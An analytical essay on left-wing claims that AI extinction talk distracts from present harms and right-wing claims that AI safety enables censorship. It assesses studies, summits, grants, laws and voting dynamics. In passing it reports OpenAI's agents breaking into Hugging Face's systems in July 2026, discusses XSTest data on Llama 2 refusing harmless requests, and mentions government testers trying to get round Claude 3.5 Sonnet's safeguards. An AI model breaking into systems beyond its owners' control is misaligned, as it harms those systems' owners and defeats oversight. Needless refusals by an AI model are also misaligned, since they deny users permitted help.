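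At the outset, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, though they thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports similar results from later research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The foundation found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. This finding is more credible because the foundation would presumably have preferred a different one.

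The experiments have limits that matter for the wider dispute. Each participant saw five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers in the spring of 2023 saw coverage of the subject for weeks. Paid survey-takers may also react differently from other people, although the samples were balanced for ideology and gender. A more basic problem is that participants can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while editors have limited front-page space and committees can hold only so many hearings. The first two studies did ask people to rank harms by impact, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi test the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. The experiments also measured attitudes, and an official could worry about both harms equally and still fund only one.

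### Newspapers, searches and summits

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as contested whether attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms. The paper leaves open how extinction talk affects political agendas, funding, the choice of experts and regulators' attention.

In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argue that people and institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole public can fix on one subject. They mainly feared that the risk of extinction from AI would crowd out climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish which subjects would lose attention. A front-page story about runaway AI might replace one about algorithmic bias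 or one about football, and it might also lead some readers to the story about bias.

Swoboda and colleagues restate the claim as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame debate around the future, and turns legislators towards AI that does not yet exist. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They reject most of the first premise. They argue that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, since it set off both the spending and the fear. They also argue that executives dominate technology policy because they already have money and power, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy while playing down the risks. Kayser-Bril uses the same history to argue the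 reverse, that AI companies have replaced the old strategy with a better one.

The paper's evidence on how companies frame the debate is thin. It cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called the historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a present embarrassment, which few critics would deny. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so readers have reason to weigh the paper's evidence separately from its conclusion.

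The figures they rely on for public attention date from 2023. In a regression on Google searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.2 in searches for algorithmic bias, a fall of 0.1 for AI ethics and a fall of 0.3 for copyright. Only the last two differ clearly from zero, and most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI. Searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics were also higher after the wave of extinction coverage in spring 2023 than in the months before it. Several critics also had more Twitter followers after the coverage, and Whittaker's and Bender's followings jumped around the time it appeared or just after. Perhaps reporters who covered the warnings also called the people who disputed them. The regression assumes that no hidden factor drives several of these searches at once, which is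 unlikely in a year when interest in AI was rising generally. It can therefore rule out a collapse of interest in present harms but not a modest loss.

International meetings offer better evidence for the critics. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, three of the four discussions on risk concerned existential danger or closely related subjects, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and job losses. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, make the institutional argument from cases like this. They find a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the "abstract and mainly hypothetical issues" that occupy some of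 the most influential international initiatives. The gap is real, but they compare the initiatives with the academic literature. Showing distraction would require comparing them with what the same governments would otherwise have discussed, which might have been bias or economic growth.

By the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, according to a commentary from Brookings, the Washington research institute. The commentary welcomed the change because resources are limited and other risks are more urgent, but it still asked policymakers to understand the existential threat. Attention to the topic rose and fell within two years, so it has not permanently taken over the policy agenda.

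Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, make the strongest recent version of this claim. They describe fear of AI as a moral panic, a sociologist's term for public alarm out of proportion to the actual harm. Most moral panics target a marginal group and are stirred up by outsiders such as politicians and newspapers, but they argue that this one comes from the people who sell AI. When debate turns to whether a future system might wipe out humanity, they say, questions about water, energy, stolen data and working conditions go "to the side".

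But the events they describe fit this poorly. They report that opposition to data centres, largely over strain on power grids and water, had become one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 midterm elections, and that places from San Francisco and New York State to Thailand had temporarily halted construction. Campaigns against these present harms got results unusually quickly, in a year when extinction was constantly in the news. Protesters at the same marches carried pictures of killer robots and statistics on chatbots' water use. The two fears may be strengthening each other, although nobody can say how much stronger the campaigns over water and labour would have been without the attention to extinction.

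Luccioni and LaCroix have a better example in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform's systems. They argue that talk of "rogue" autonomous agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the machine's behaviour, when ordinary law on cybersecurity and product safety could have dealt with it. The incident got plenty of coverage, so a count of articles would miss this kind of distraction, which would instead affect who took the blame. The incident also gives the other side some support, because it weakens Hanna and Bender's premise that an AI system going beyond its owners' control is imaginary.

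### Grants and laws

Funding is the easiest thing to count, but the published counts are small. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations, based on grants from two American foundations, Ford and MacArthur. The table divides each grant by the number of years it covers. The Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased systems such as faulty facial recognition, and AI for the People works on AI and racial justice.

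| Recipient and funder | Earlier grant, per year | Later grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League, from Ford | $114,000 (2021) | $443,000 (August 2023) |
| DAIR, from Ford | $333,000 (2021) | $550,000 (August 2023) |
| AI for the People, from MacArthur | $100,000 (2021) | $175,000 (2023) |

On 1 November 2023 ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years. So the best-known critics were not short of money in the months after the extinction statement. But DAIR also had a two-year MacArthur grant of $1 million from 2021, so its total income may have fallen when that ran out. Foundations decide slowly, so the larger grants of 2023 may reflect choices they made before the statement appeared.

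Much larger sums have gone to work on extinction risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and the money put people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Critics can fairly say that this gives one set of experts an advantage when officials look for advice. The spending would distract from present harms if the donors would otherwise have paid for work on bias or labour, but many of them came to AI through their interest in extinction and seem unlikely to have funded DAIR. Critics have a stronger complaint about the staff placed in government than about the grants, because a ministry has a limited number of posts and an adviser who knows about one kind of harm may overlook another.

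The critics' most specific example about legislation comes from the EU. Kayser-Bril notes that earlier official papers on AI risk, such as a 2016 American paper and a 2021 European Commission paper, did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and then praised the American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. His timing is imprecise, since the Commission's main proposal to loosen the Act came more than two years after the speech, in November 2025. The Commission presented that proposal as a way to simplify the rules for business, a motive that does not depend on concern about extinction.

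Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, also argue that extinction narratives shift governance towards speculative long-term risks. Yet they describe the AI Act as a law that deals with present harms and credit critical scholars with informing it. Their study can't settle the question, because they analyse one manifesto-style text from each of three camps and don't examine budgets or votes.

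American policymakers kept addressing present harms after the statement. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, along with reporting duties for the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending both the bias provisions and the model reports. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, and signed laws against deepfakes. In 2025 he signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and another on companion chatbots.

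Luccioni and LaCroix reply that no regulation yet holds developers accountable for false output, discrimination or breach of copyright. That is a serious failure if true, but corporate lobbying and a government hostile to regulation would also explain it. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are possible in principle. For example, a regulator worried about bias might try to clean training data, while one worried about extinction might think this pointless.

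### Whether a shift would be a mistake

Even if extinction talk did take attention from present harms, someone would still have to show that the attention was better spent on those harms. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price makes this his main argument against *Nature*. He first replied in July 2023 in *Nature and the Machines*, written with Matthew Connelly (Price and Connelly 2023). Both had ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which has an obvious stake in the question.

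Price's principle is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the true figure at about 1 in 100. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he takes this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could cause human extinction. Anyone who wants to ignore the danger must therefore be extremely sure it is unlikely. Price argues that the editors of *Nature* had no body of expertise that could justify such certainty.

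He also addresses the objection that, by this reasoning, any tiny probability of a huge loss would forbid everything. He replies that the estimated probabilities for AI are far from tiny and come from leading scientists in the field. This will not persuade critics who trace those scientists' worry to the TESCREAL movements, since they doubt the estimates.

The principle is a good answer to the editorial's tone but a weaker guide to budgets. It implies that a government should take extinction seriously, but not whether the next million dollars should go to tests for dangerous models or to lawyers for people whom software has wrongly denied benefits. Price advises working on both together, because decisions about today's AI constrain later ones. The critics in Noema similarly think that work on present concerns would also reduce long-term danger, and the AI researchers Brauner and Chan make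 a similar case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 essay for TIME. Some policies, such as independent audits and legal liability for developers, plainly serve both aims, and in those cases extinction talk can hardly take anything from present harms. The dispute matters most for limited resources that have to go one way or the other, such as a small agency's inspectors.

### What would settle it

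Only the claim about individual concern has been tested in experiments, and most of the evidence is against it. The evidence on agendas consists of searches from 2023, some reasonable readings of summits, and a year in which present harms did well politically. The claim about money and regulation remains largely untested, because the grant data above cover a few organisations and end in 2023, and the examples from law do not show what legislators would otherwise have done.

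Researchers could fill this gap with fairly ordinary methods. To study effects on agendas, they could sort several years of newspaper articles and committee hearings by the harm they discuss, then look at the weeks after sudden events such as the May 2023 statement or Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. If coverage of bias, surveillance and labour fell below its earlier trend while coverage of extinction rose, that would be evidence of crowding out. A rise in both would count against it. Researchers could also run an experiment in which legislative staff or newspaper editors divide a fixed number of hearings or pages among issues. This would test the trade-off, which ratings cannot do when participants are free to rate every issue highly.

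Testing whether attention to extinction risk diverts money from present harms would require complete grant records from 2018 to 2026, matched by foundation. Since almost every AI budget was rising in those years, researchers would do better to compare foundations that took up extinction risk with similar ones that never did. If spending on bias and labour slowed only in the first group, the critics would have the evidence they have so far lacked.

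## How did AI safety come to be accused of censorship?

Critics on the left fear that talk of extinction pushes bias off the agenda. Critics on the right who make the censorship charge fear almost the reverse, that companies and officials use the name "safety" to bring rules about bias and acceptable opinion into AI systems. Some make the strong charge that AI safety is a project to control what people and machines may say. Others make a weaker charge, which gets less publicity but is harder to answer. They accept that most safety researchers sincerely fear catastrophe, but argue that a censor could easily take over the offices, tests and training methods those researchers build.

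### From "woke AI" to the "thought police"

Elon Musk made an early form of the complaint in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. He wrote that training AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie, and that the danger was deadly. The following April he promised a rival called "TruthGPT", and in July 2023 he launched his company xAI. Musk had signed the March 2023 call for a pause and still worried about catastrophe. He saw "woke" AI as a safety problem because he thought a machine trained to lie would be more dangerous.

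Andreessen (2023) turned the complaint against the field in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his investment firm published on 6 June, a week after the extinction statement. He treats "Will AI kill us all?" and "Will AI ruin our society?" as separate questions. He answers the first by saying that AI is code that people own and control, with no wish to kill anyone. Under the second, he discusses hate speech and misinformation and compares AI with social media. Every platform bans some things, such as child pornography or incitement to violence, and few people object. But once the machinery for removing content exists, he argues, governments and pressure groups keep finding new uses for it. He expected the same to happen with AI, with higher stakes, because AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". Fortune (2023) quoted that phrase and his warning not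 to let the "thought police" suppress AI.

Andreessen's slippery-slope argument was about content rules, and in June 2023 he did not apply it to people who feared extinction. He noted that they resented losing the word "safety" to people with other concerns, and that some now called their own subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". His charge against them was that sincere believers in AI doom help executives who want the government to protect them from competitors. He compared them to the Baptists in an economists' fable about Prohibition, who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol but helped the bootleggers who profited from the ban.

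Four months later he had dropped the distinction. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", 404 Media reported, listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names for a single "demoralization campaign" against technology that had lasted six decades. By that account, researchers who test whether a model can help make a bioweapon belong to the same campaign as moderators who delete Facebook posts.

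The best-known example used to support the charge is the set of images Google's Gemini generated in February 2024. In December 2024 Andreessen cited the "black George Washington" as proof that AI companies were "born to be censorship machines", according to MRC Free Speech America (2024), a project of a conservative media-monitoring group. He added that many social media censors had moved into AI and were doing the same work there. UnHerd (2024) reported his view that political control of AI was "a thousand times more dangerous" than that of social media, because AI would run health care, schools and government. The Gemini episode is good evidence that a developer can build a social preference into a product and get absurd results. But Google had adjusted the image generator to show a wider range of people, not to prevent a catastrophe.

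### The House report of December 2024

On 5 December 2024, President-elect Trump chose David Sacks to oversee policy on AI and cryptocurrency, and said Sacks would steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship". On 18 December, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government published *Censorship's Next Frontier*. The report describes two threats. One is that governments will use AI to censor people by finding and suppressing posts faster than human moderators could. The other is that governments will censor AI by pressing developers to change what their models say.

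The subcommittee had already investigated the use of AI to censor people. Harriet Hageman, a member who helped to oversee its interim report of February 2024, summarises the report in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. The report accused the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, of giving universities and non-profit groups multi-million-dollar grants for tools to censor speech "at scale", and of hiding its role. The projects are weak evidence against AI safety, because they were misinformation research that used AI to sort posts, and nobody on them was trying to keep an advanced system under control.

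The worry about censored AI does bear on AI safety. The staff objected that the Biden administration had pressed companies to advance equity, prevent algorithmic discrimination and reduce biased output. They also cited the agreements that the US AI Safety Institute had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Republicans who believed that officials had pressured social media companies to remove lawful posts saw a similar arrangement, with a government office involved while a private company decided what its product would do. The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had given them another reason for suspicion that July, when it published a guide to generative AI that listed "information integrity" and harmful bias as risks, along with help in making chemical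 and biological weapons.

The institute and its British counterpart published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, the day the House report appeared. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For Sonnet, they also tried to get round the model's safeguards. This work comes closest to the charge of censorship, since many safeguards are refusals, but the testers were checking whether the model would keep refusing malicious requests. Neither evaluation had a category for political opinions.

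The House report is about equity and misinformation, and its argument hardly depends on fears of extinction. Its recommendations go further than its evidence. The staff advised Congress to keep officials and outside intermediaries away from companies' decisions about misinformation and bias, to stop funding research related to censorship, and to end American involvement in foreign AI rules that threaten free speech. A government could do all of this and still test models for dangerous abilities. But the staff also warned against regulation that gives officials leverage over AI companies, and a compulsory safety test gives them leverage whatever it tests for.

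A Senate Commerce Committee report explains more clearly why an honest safety office might still be a risk. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with support from both parties to protect national security. The report claims that the Biden administration turned the agency into an unaccountable censor, and that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" are now turning their attention to AI. Someone who accepts this history can distrust a new AI agency without doubting the motives of its first staff. The history is disputed, as are closely related claims about the Election Integrity Partnership, a Stanford-led project that reported election rumours to platforms.

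In March 2025 Jim Jordan, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent company and Nvidia, but not Musk's xAI. He wanted their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech through AI. The Associated Press described the demands as subpoenas, which compel an answer, while TechCrunch described them as letters of request. An email from an official telling a developer to change a model's answer about an election would support the charge of censorship far better than any argument about the meaning of "safety".

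### Federal rules against "woke" AI

The Trump administration then made its own rules about what models should say. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and stay ideologically neutral. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, quotes the order's demand that models "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk guidance.

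The same plan also called for the government to keep evaluating frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials who strongly opposed "woke" AI apparently had no trouble separating weapons tests from rules about opinion, which weakens the claim that the two always come together.

Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarises a 2025 dispute over Sacks's view that people should fear AI that controls information more than AI that kills everyone. In December 2025 he called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling", a remark Smith quotes. Smith's best counterexample is a widely used hospital algorithm that researchers found assigned Black patients half the care it assigned to equally sick white patients. Correcting it would change who gets treatment without stopping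 anyone from expressing an opinion. Sacks's objection is stronger for a chatbot's answers about history or politics than for software that allocates care.

Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, pushed the argument further in 2025 by pressing AI companies over chatbots that ranked Trump low among presidents. He called this a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* argues that under the traditional reading of the First Amendment, the ranking is none of the government's business. Bailey, a state official, wanted companies to change a political answer, which is the conduct the House staff had warned against.

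### The attack on Humans First

In the autumn of 2025, Sacks's main accusation was that grants from Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving) had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. According to Fortune (2025), his evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, compared with 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll shows a large difference in attitudes but not its cause. Sacks was accusing the field of persuading people, not of silencing them.

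On 1 March 2026, replying to an old video of Andreessen, he connected the field to the censorship charge by writing that Biden's AI officials had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026) says the post drew nearly 60 million views. Some of them did, including Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, who joined Anthropic in 2025. Her move gives critics a reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but it isn't evidence that anyone suppressed speech.

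The same month, Jordan Schachtel of The Dossier attacked Humans First, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. His *Astroturf and EA Dollars* argues that the group was "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists had built to win over conservatives. Schachtel reports that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated it while they worked at the Center for AI Safety, the charity behind the extinction statement, and that the charity had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, became a co-founder of Humans First.

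Schachtel also describes a January 2026 conference in New Orleans, where about 90 political and civic leaders worked on a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Its signatories included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Progressive Democrats of America and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. Sacks shared Schachtel's work and called Humans First "a censorship power play". By The Dossier's own account, the post drew more than 21 million views, and Musk called the findings "troubling".

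Schachtel was right about the origins of Humans First, which the Miami Herald also reports was a spin-off from the Center for AI Safety. He gives much less support for the censorship claim. His essay says the group wanted state bills of rights for AI, held town halls and opposed corporate influence. He predicts that effective altruists would write and enforce the standards behind such laws, but he quotes no provision from any bill that would restrict opinions. He also grants that Bannon and Beck may have reached their doubts about AI independently, through years of commentary on transhumanism and Silicon Valley's power, and from a biblical outlook. If so, their support for regulation is hard to explain as a progressive plan to control speech.

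Humans First then took up the free-speech grievance. In April 2026 it gave up on building a cross-party coalition, let its progressive staff leave to form another organisation, and made Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, its chair. The Dossier dismissed her as "window dressing" but quoted her opening statement, in which she said that the billionaires who "deplatformed President Trump and silenced covid dissent" now wanted unchecked power to build dangerous AI. Kremer saw technology companies' earlier censorship as a reason to regulate them.

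In May, more than 60 Trump allies signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have potentially dangerous frontier AI models vetted and approved before release. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), also attacks "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. It makes the same populist argument as Schachtel, but against the companies. It shows how much power a vetting scheme would give the president, which is a fair concern whichever party holds the office.

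Schachtel was more measured in one of his September 2026 essays in The Dossier. It divides "AI Doomers" into activists who want to halt AI and companies, above all Anthropic, that want to manage it. Schachtel thinks most of them are sincere and accepts that some safety work "addresses genuine concerns". His complaint, which is close to the weaker version of the charge, is that the meaning of "safety" can be stretched. He recalls that the "trust and safety" departments of social media companies began with misinformation and ended, in his view, as a censorship regime that the Biden administration endorsed.

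He was harsher about effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* calls it a "secular cult", says its thinking comes close to eugenics, and objects that longtermism lets trillions of hypothetical people outweigh those alive today. Émile Torres makes the last two criticisms from the left.

Official attacks that month went well beyond the issue of speech. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Trump called AI risk a hoax, that Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", and that a White House memo called the movement catastrophist, globalist and cult-like. Sacks had already adapted the right's phrase "censorship industrial complex" into "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times,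 2026), a November report by the news agency AFP, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replies that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them sincerely. His reply may reduce hostility to the movement, but it does not address whether safety methods restrict speech.

### How safety training limits what a model says

Safety training does restrict what models say. A newly trained language model will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a weapon. Developers then have people or another model compare pairs of answers, and train the model further to make the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" does part of this with a list of written principles. The model generates an answer, a criticism of that answer under one of the principles, and a revised answer, and developers train it on the revisions. Many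 companies also run separate filters that block certain requests or outputs.

A model can be trained to refuse requests on almost any subject. A company that has trained a model to refuse recipes for nerve agents could train it to refuse jokes about a politician by changing the examples. A 2026 position paper from LMU Munich argues that the methods of AI safety can also suppress legitimate speech. China is already an example. Rules in force there since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek avoids questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

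Safety training can also cause needless refusals by accident. Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a test with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused far fewer. Both companies had trained their models to be safe, so the difference suggests that developers can avoid many needless refusals by training more carefully. But a user who gets a needless refusal can't tell whether clumsy training or a deliberate policy caused it.

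The right has some systematic evidence of political bias too. The researcher David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and reported in 2024 that most of their answers were left of centre. Base models, which had not had the later tuning, scored nearer the centre. This is what we would expect if tuning introduced the bias, but Rozado warned that the base models' answers were too incoherent to support a firm conclusion. Even if tuning is the cause, developers tune models to be polite, helpful and pleasant to use as well as safe, and the people who rate the answers may be influenced by their own politics.

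Schachtel relies on a single question that Musk has promoted, whether a chatbot would misgender the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. He says that ChatGPT and Claude lecture the user instead of answering yes or no. If so, that is poor judgement, since one rude remark is trivial beside a nuclear war. People worried about catastrophe should also want to fix this, because a model that cannot rank those two harms is badly aligned.

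### Testing for weapons and the power to license

Developers can act on tests for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or planning the production of a toxin, without changing a model's answers about gender, climate or elections. The resulting safeguards will keep some information from users, and people can reasonably disagree about how much biology or hacking a model should explain. But their views depend more on their tolerance for risk than on their party.

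Persuasion is a harder case. A test can measure how well a model changes people's minds on any topic, but a company that limits this ability has to decide which political messages the model may still write. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, its plan for catastrophic risks, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. Until OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025, the framework did extend to political speech.

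The critics' best argument is that a regulator with the power to delay a product could use it to influence what models say. If a federal body had to approve every powerful model before release, its officials would not need a law on speech. They could ask for another round of tests, or tell the company that an answer about vaccines had caused concern, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would probably comply. The worry has some support outside AI. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its advocacy for gun rights. Schachtel makes a similar prediction about AI in The Dossier's essay on thought control, which warns that a president like Gavin Newsom would let companies widen their definition of "harmful content" gradually and out of public view.

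Newsom's record as governor of California only partly supports this prediction. In September 2024 he signed a law against deceptive altered videos of election candidates, and two weeks later a federal judge blocked most of it because it likely violated the First Amendment. That same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. A politician may therefore be willing to regulate political speech and still reject a safety bill. The safety law he signed in 2025 defines a catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, so it would be hard to treat an opinion as one.

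Schachtel also argues that people who demand a total halt to AI make demands for content rules look moderate by comparison. This is possible, but national policy in 2025 and 2026 gives it little support. Warnings of extinction became much more prominent, while the Trump administration tried to remove references to bias and misinformation from federal guidance. The left's claim that extinction warnings are a distraction also implies the opposite effect.

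The danger from a licensing body depends a lot on what the law allows it to test. Congress could limit it to a short list of physical and cyber harms, bar it from scoring political opinions, and require it to publish its correspondence with developers. Companies could still yield to informal pressure, but outsiders would be more likely to find out. Schachtel's September essay opposes any "permissioned" system, mainly because he expects its gatekeepers to favour established companies and exclude open-source rivals. Limits on testing for opinion would not answer that objection, because a regulator could ignore politics entirely and still make it too expensive for small developers to compete.

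## How can attack from both sides weaken a field, and how can it protect one?

A government office that tests AI models needs money from legislators, who may dislike it for opposite reasons. A left-wing critic may want to spend the money on bias and labour conditions, while a right-wing critic may want to close the office before it starts to police opinion. These objections can add up, because a vote against funding counts the same whatever the reason for it. The critics can also block each other, because people who share only a dislike of the office have trouble agreeing on what to do instead.

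### Ends against the middle

Suppose a chamber of 100 members has 30 left critics of a field, 40 supporters and 30 right critics. The field's main office loses its budget unless the chamber renews it each year. The left critics vote no because the office ignores present harms, and the right critics vote no because they expect the office to control speech. Renewal fails 60 to 40, although the two groups of critics want opposite things and the supporters are the largest group.

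Political scientists call this an ends-against-the-middle vote. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, in *Ends Against the Middle*, give two examples from the 2019–2020 US House of Representatives. Republicans opposed a bill to prevent a government shutdown because it had no money for a border wall, while some left-wing Democrats opposed it because it did not cut border detention enough. Republicans also attacked a spending bill for raising domestic spending and cutting the military, while Rashida Tlaib, a left-wing Democrat, attacked it for giving the "military industrial complex" a $733 billion windfall.

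The usual statistical models of ideology assume that the chance of a yes vote rises or falls steadily from left to right. They therefore placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the most left-wing House Democrats, among the party's most conservative members because she often voted with Republicans. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use a model in which the chance of a yes vote peaks at the bill's position on the left-right scale and falls in both directions. With one illustrative setting, a member at the peak votes yes 73% of the time, and a member two units away on either side does so only 29% of the time. They estimate that nearly 17% of that House's roll calls fit this pattern, as did between 1 in 10 and 1 in 3 across both chambers since 2007.

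Few of these votes defeat a bill, and the House passed the shutdown measure easily. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) studies a narrower behaviour, in which members of the majority party vote against a bill they prefer to the status quo. Fowler and Lewis estimate about three such votes on each bill where one was possible, and find only two cases since the late 1880s in which protest votes changed the result. But they count a protest only when at least 90% of the majority party votes yes, which leaves out larger revolts.

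In June 2013 the House rejected the farm bill by 234 votes to 195. According to Food Business News' *House rejects farm bill by vote of 234 to 195* (2013), 62 Republicans voted no, more than a quarter of those voting, many of them because it cut too little from food aid or farm support. Democrats opposed it by 172 to 24, mainly because it cut food aid by $20.5 billion over ten years. This shows that opponents on both sides can together defeat a large bill that the leadership wants.

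The imaginary chamber leaves out party discipline. Lesniewski and Kelly, in *Vote studies*, report that most of one party opposed most of the other in a record 85.3% of roll calls in 2025. When members vote this way, a field's fate depends mainly on which party controls the chamber. Such votes can still include a revolt from both ends. The farm bill vote would count as such a vote, since most Republicans voted yes and most Democrats voted no. Party leaders also still lose votes. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) reports several high-profile setbacks for the Republican House leadership in 2025, including defeats on motions to bring bills to the floor.

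A left critic who votes down the budget ends up with no office, which may be worse by that critic's own standards than the existing one. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery discuss two possible reasons for such a vote, which are to show voters an uncompromising record and to hold out for a better bill later. A member with either motive might change sides. In the imaginary chamber, the budget passes by 51 to 49 if 11 of the 60 critics decide that a flawed office is better than none. Fowler and Lewis find that Ocasio-Cortez and Barbara Lee, another Democrat with a very liberal voting record, differed greatly in how often they cast protest votes, so members of the same wing don't always vote together.

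### No party defends the field

Politicians can also attack a field because they risk nothing by doing so. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, uses this to explain why David Sacks repeatedly criticised effective altruists and AI safety advocates, even though people who feared for jobs were more hostile to technology. Powerful Republicans shared the worries about jobs and mental health, he notes, so dismissing them would have started a fight inside the party, but there were "no AI safety senators" to offend. Leicht is guessing at a motive, and he also mentions other explanations, including old disputes within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own mistakes.

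Attacks from both sides make such senators harder to find. A Democrat who takes up AI safety annoys activists who see it as a distraction, and a Republican who does so annoys those who see it as a cover for censorship. Neither gains many votes if the public ranks the issue low, as it still did in the 2026 polling.

The American independent counsel shows what attack from both sides can do to an institution whose legal authority has an expiry date. Congress created the post after the Watergate scandal so that a prosecutor could investigate the government without answering to it. The Independent reported when the law finally expired that Congress had renewed it every five years, with one short lapse. The Los Angeles Times' *Independent Counsel Law Faces Reform--Or Demise* describes Republican complaints about Lawrence Walsh's six-year investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms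 sales to Iran. Democrats, many of whom had led the way in passing the law, turned against it after Kenneth Starr investigated President Clinton.

By 1999 the post had few defenders. Starr himself told Congress not to renew the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Starr to Oppose Prosecutor Law Renewal*, and Attorney General Janet Reno agreed. The law expired on 30 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of “Special Counsels”* (2002) explains that the special counsels who took over such cases work under the ultimate control of the attorney general. The mainstream of each party had a grievance because each had seen its own president investigated. Researchers rarely give both parties such a direct reason to dislike them, so the case is better evidence of how an institution without defenders ends than of how likely a research field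 is to lose its defenders.

### Critics borrow each other's arguments

One political side can adopt the other's argument without adopting its remedy. Timnit Gebru and Sacks, for example, both accuse AI companies of regulatory capture but disagree about what the government should do.

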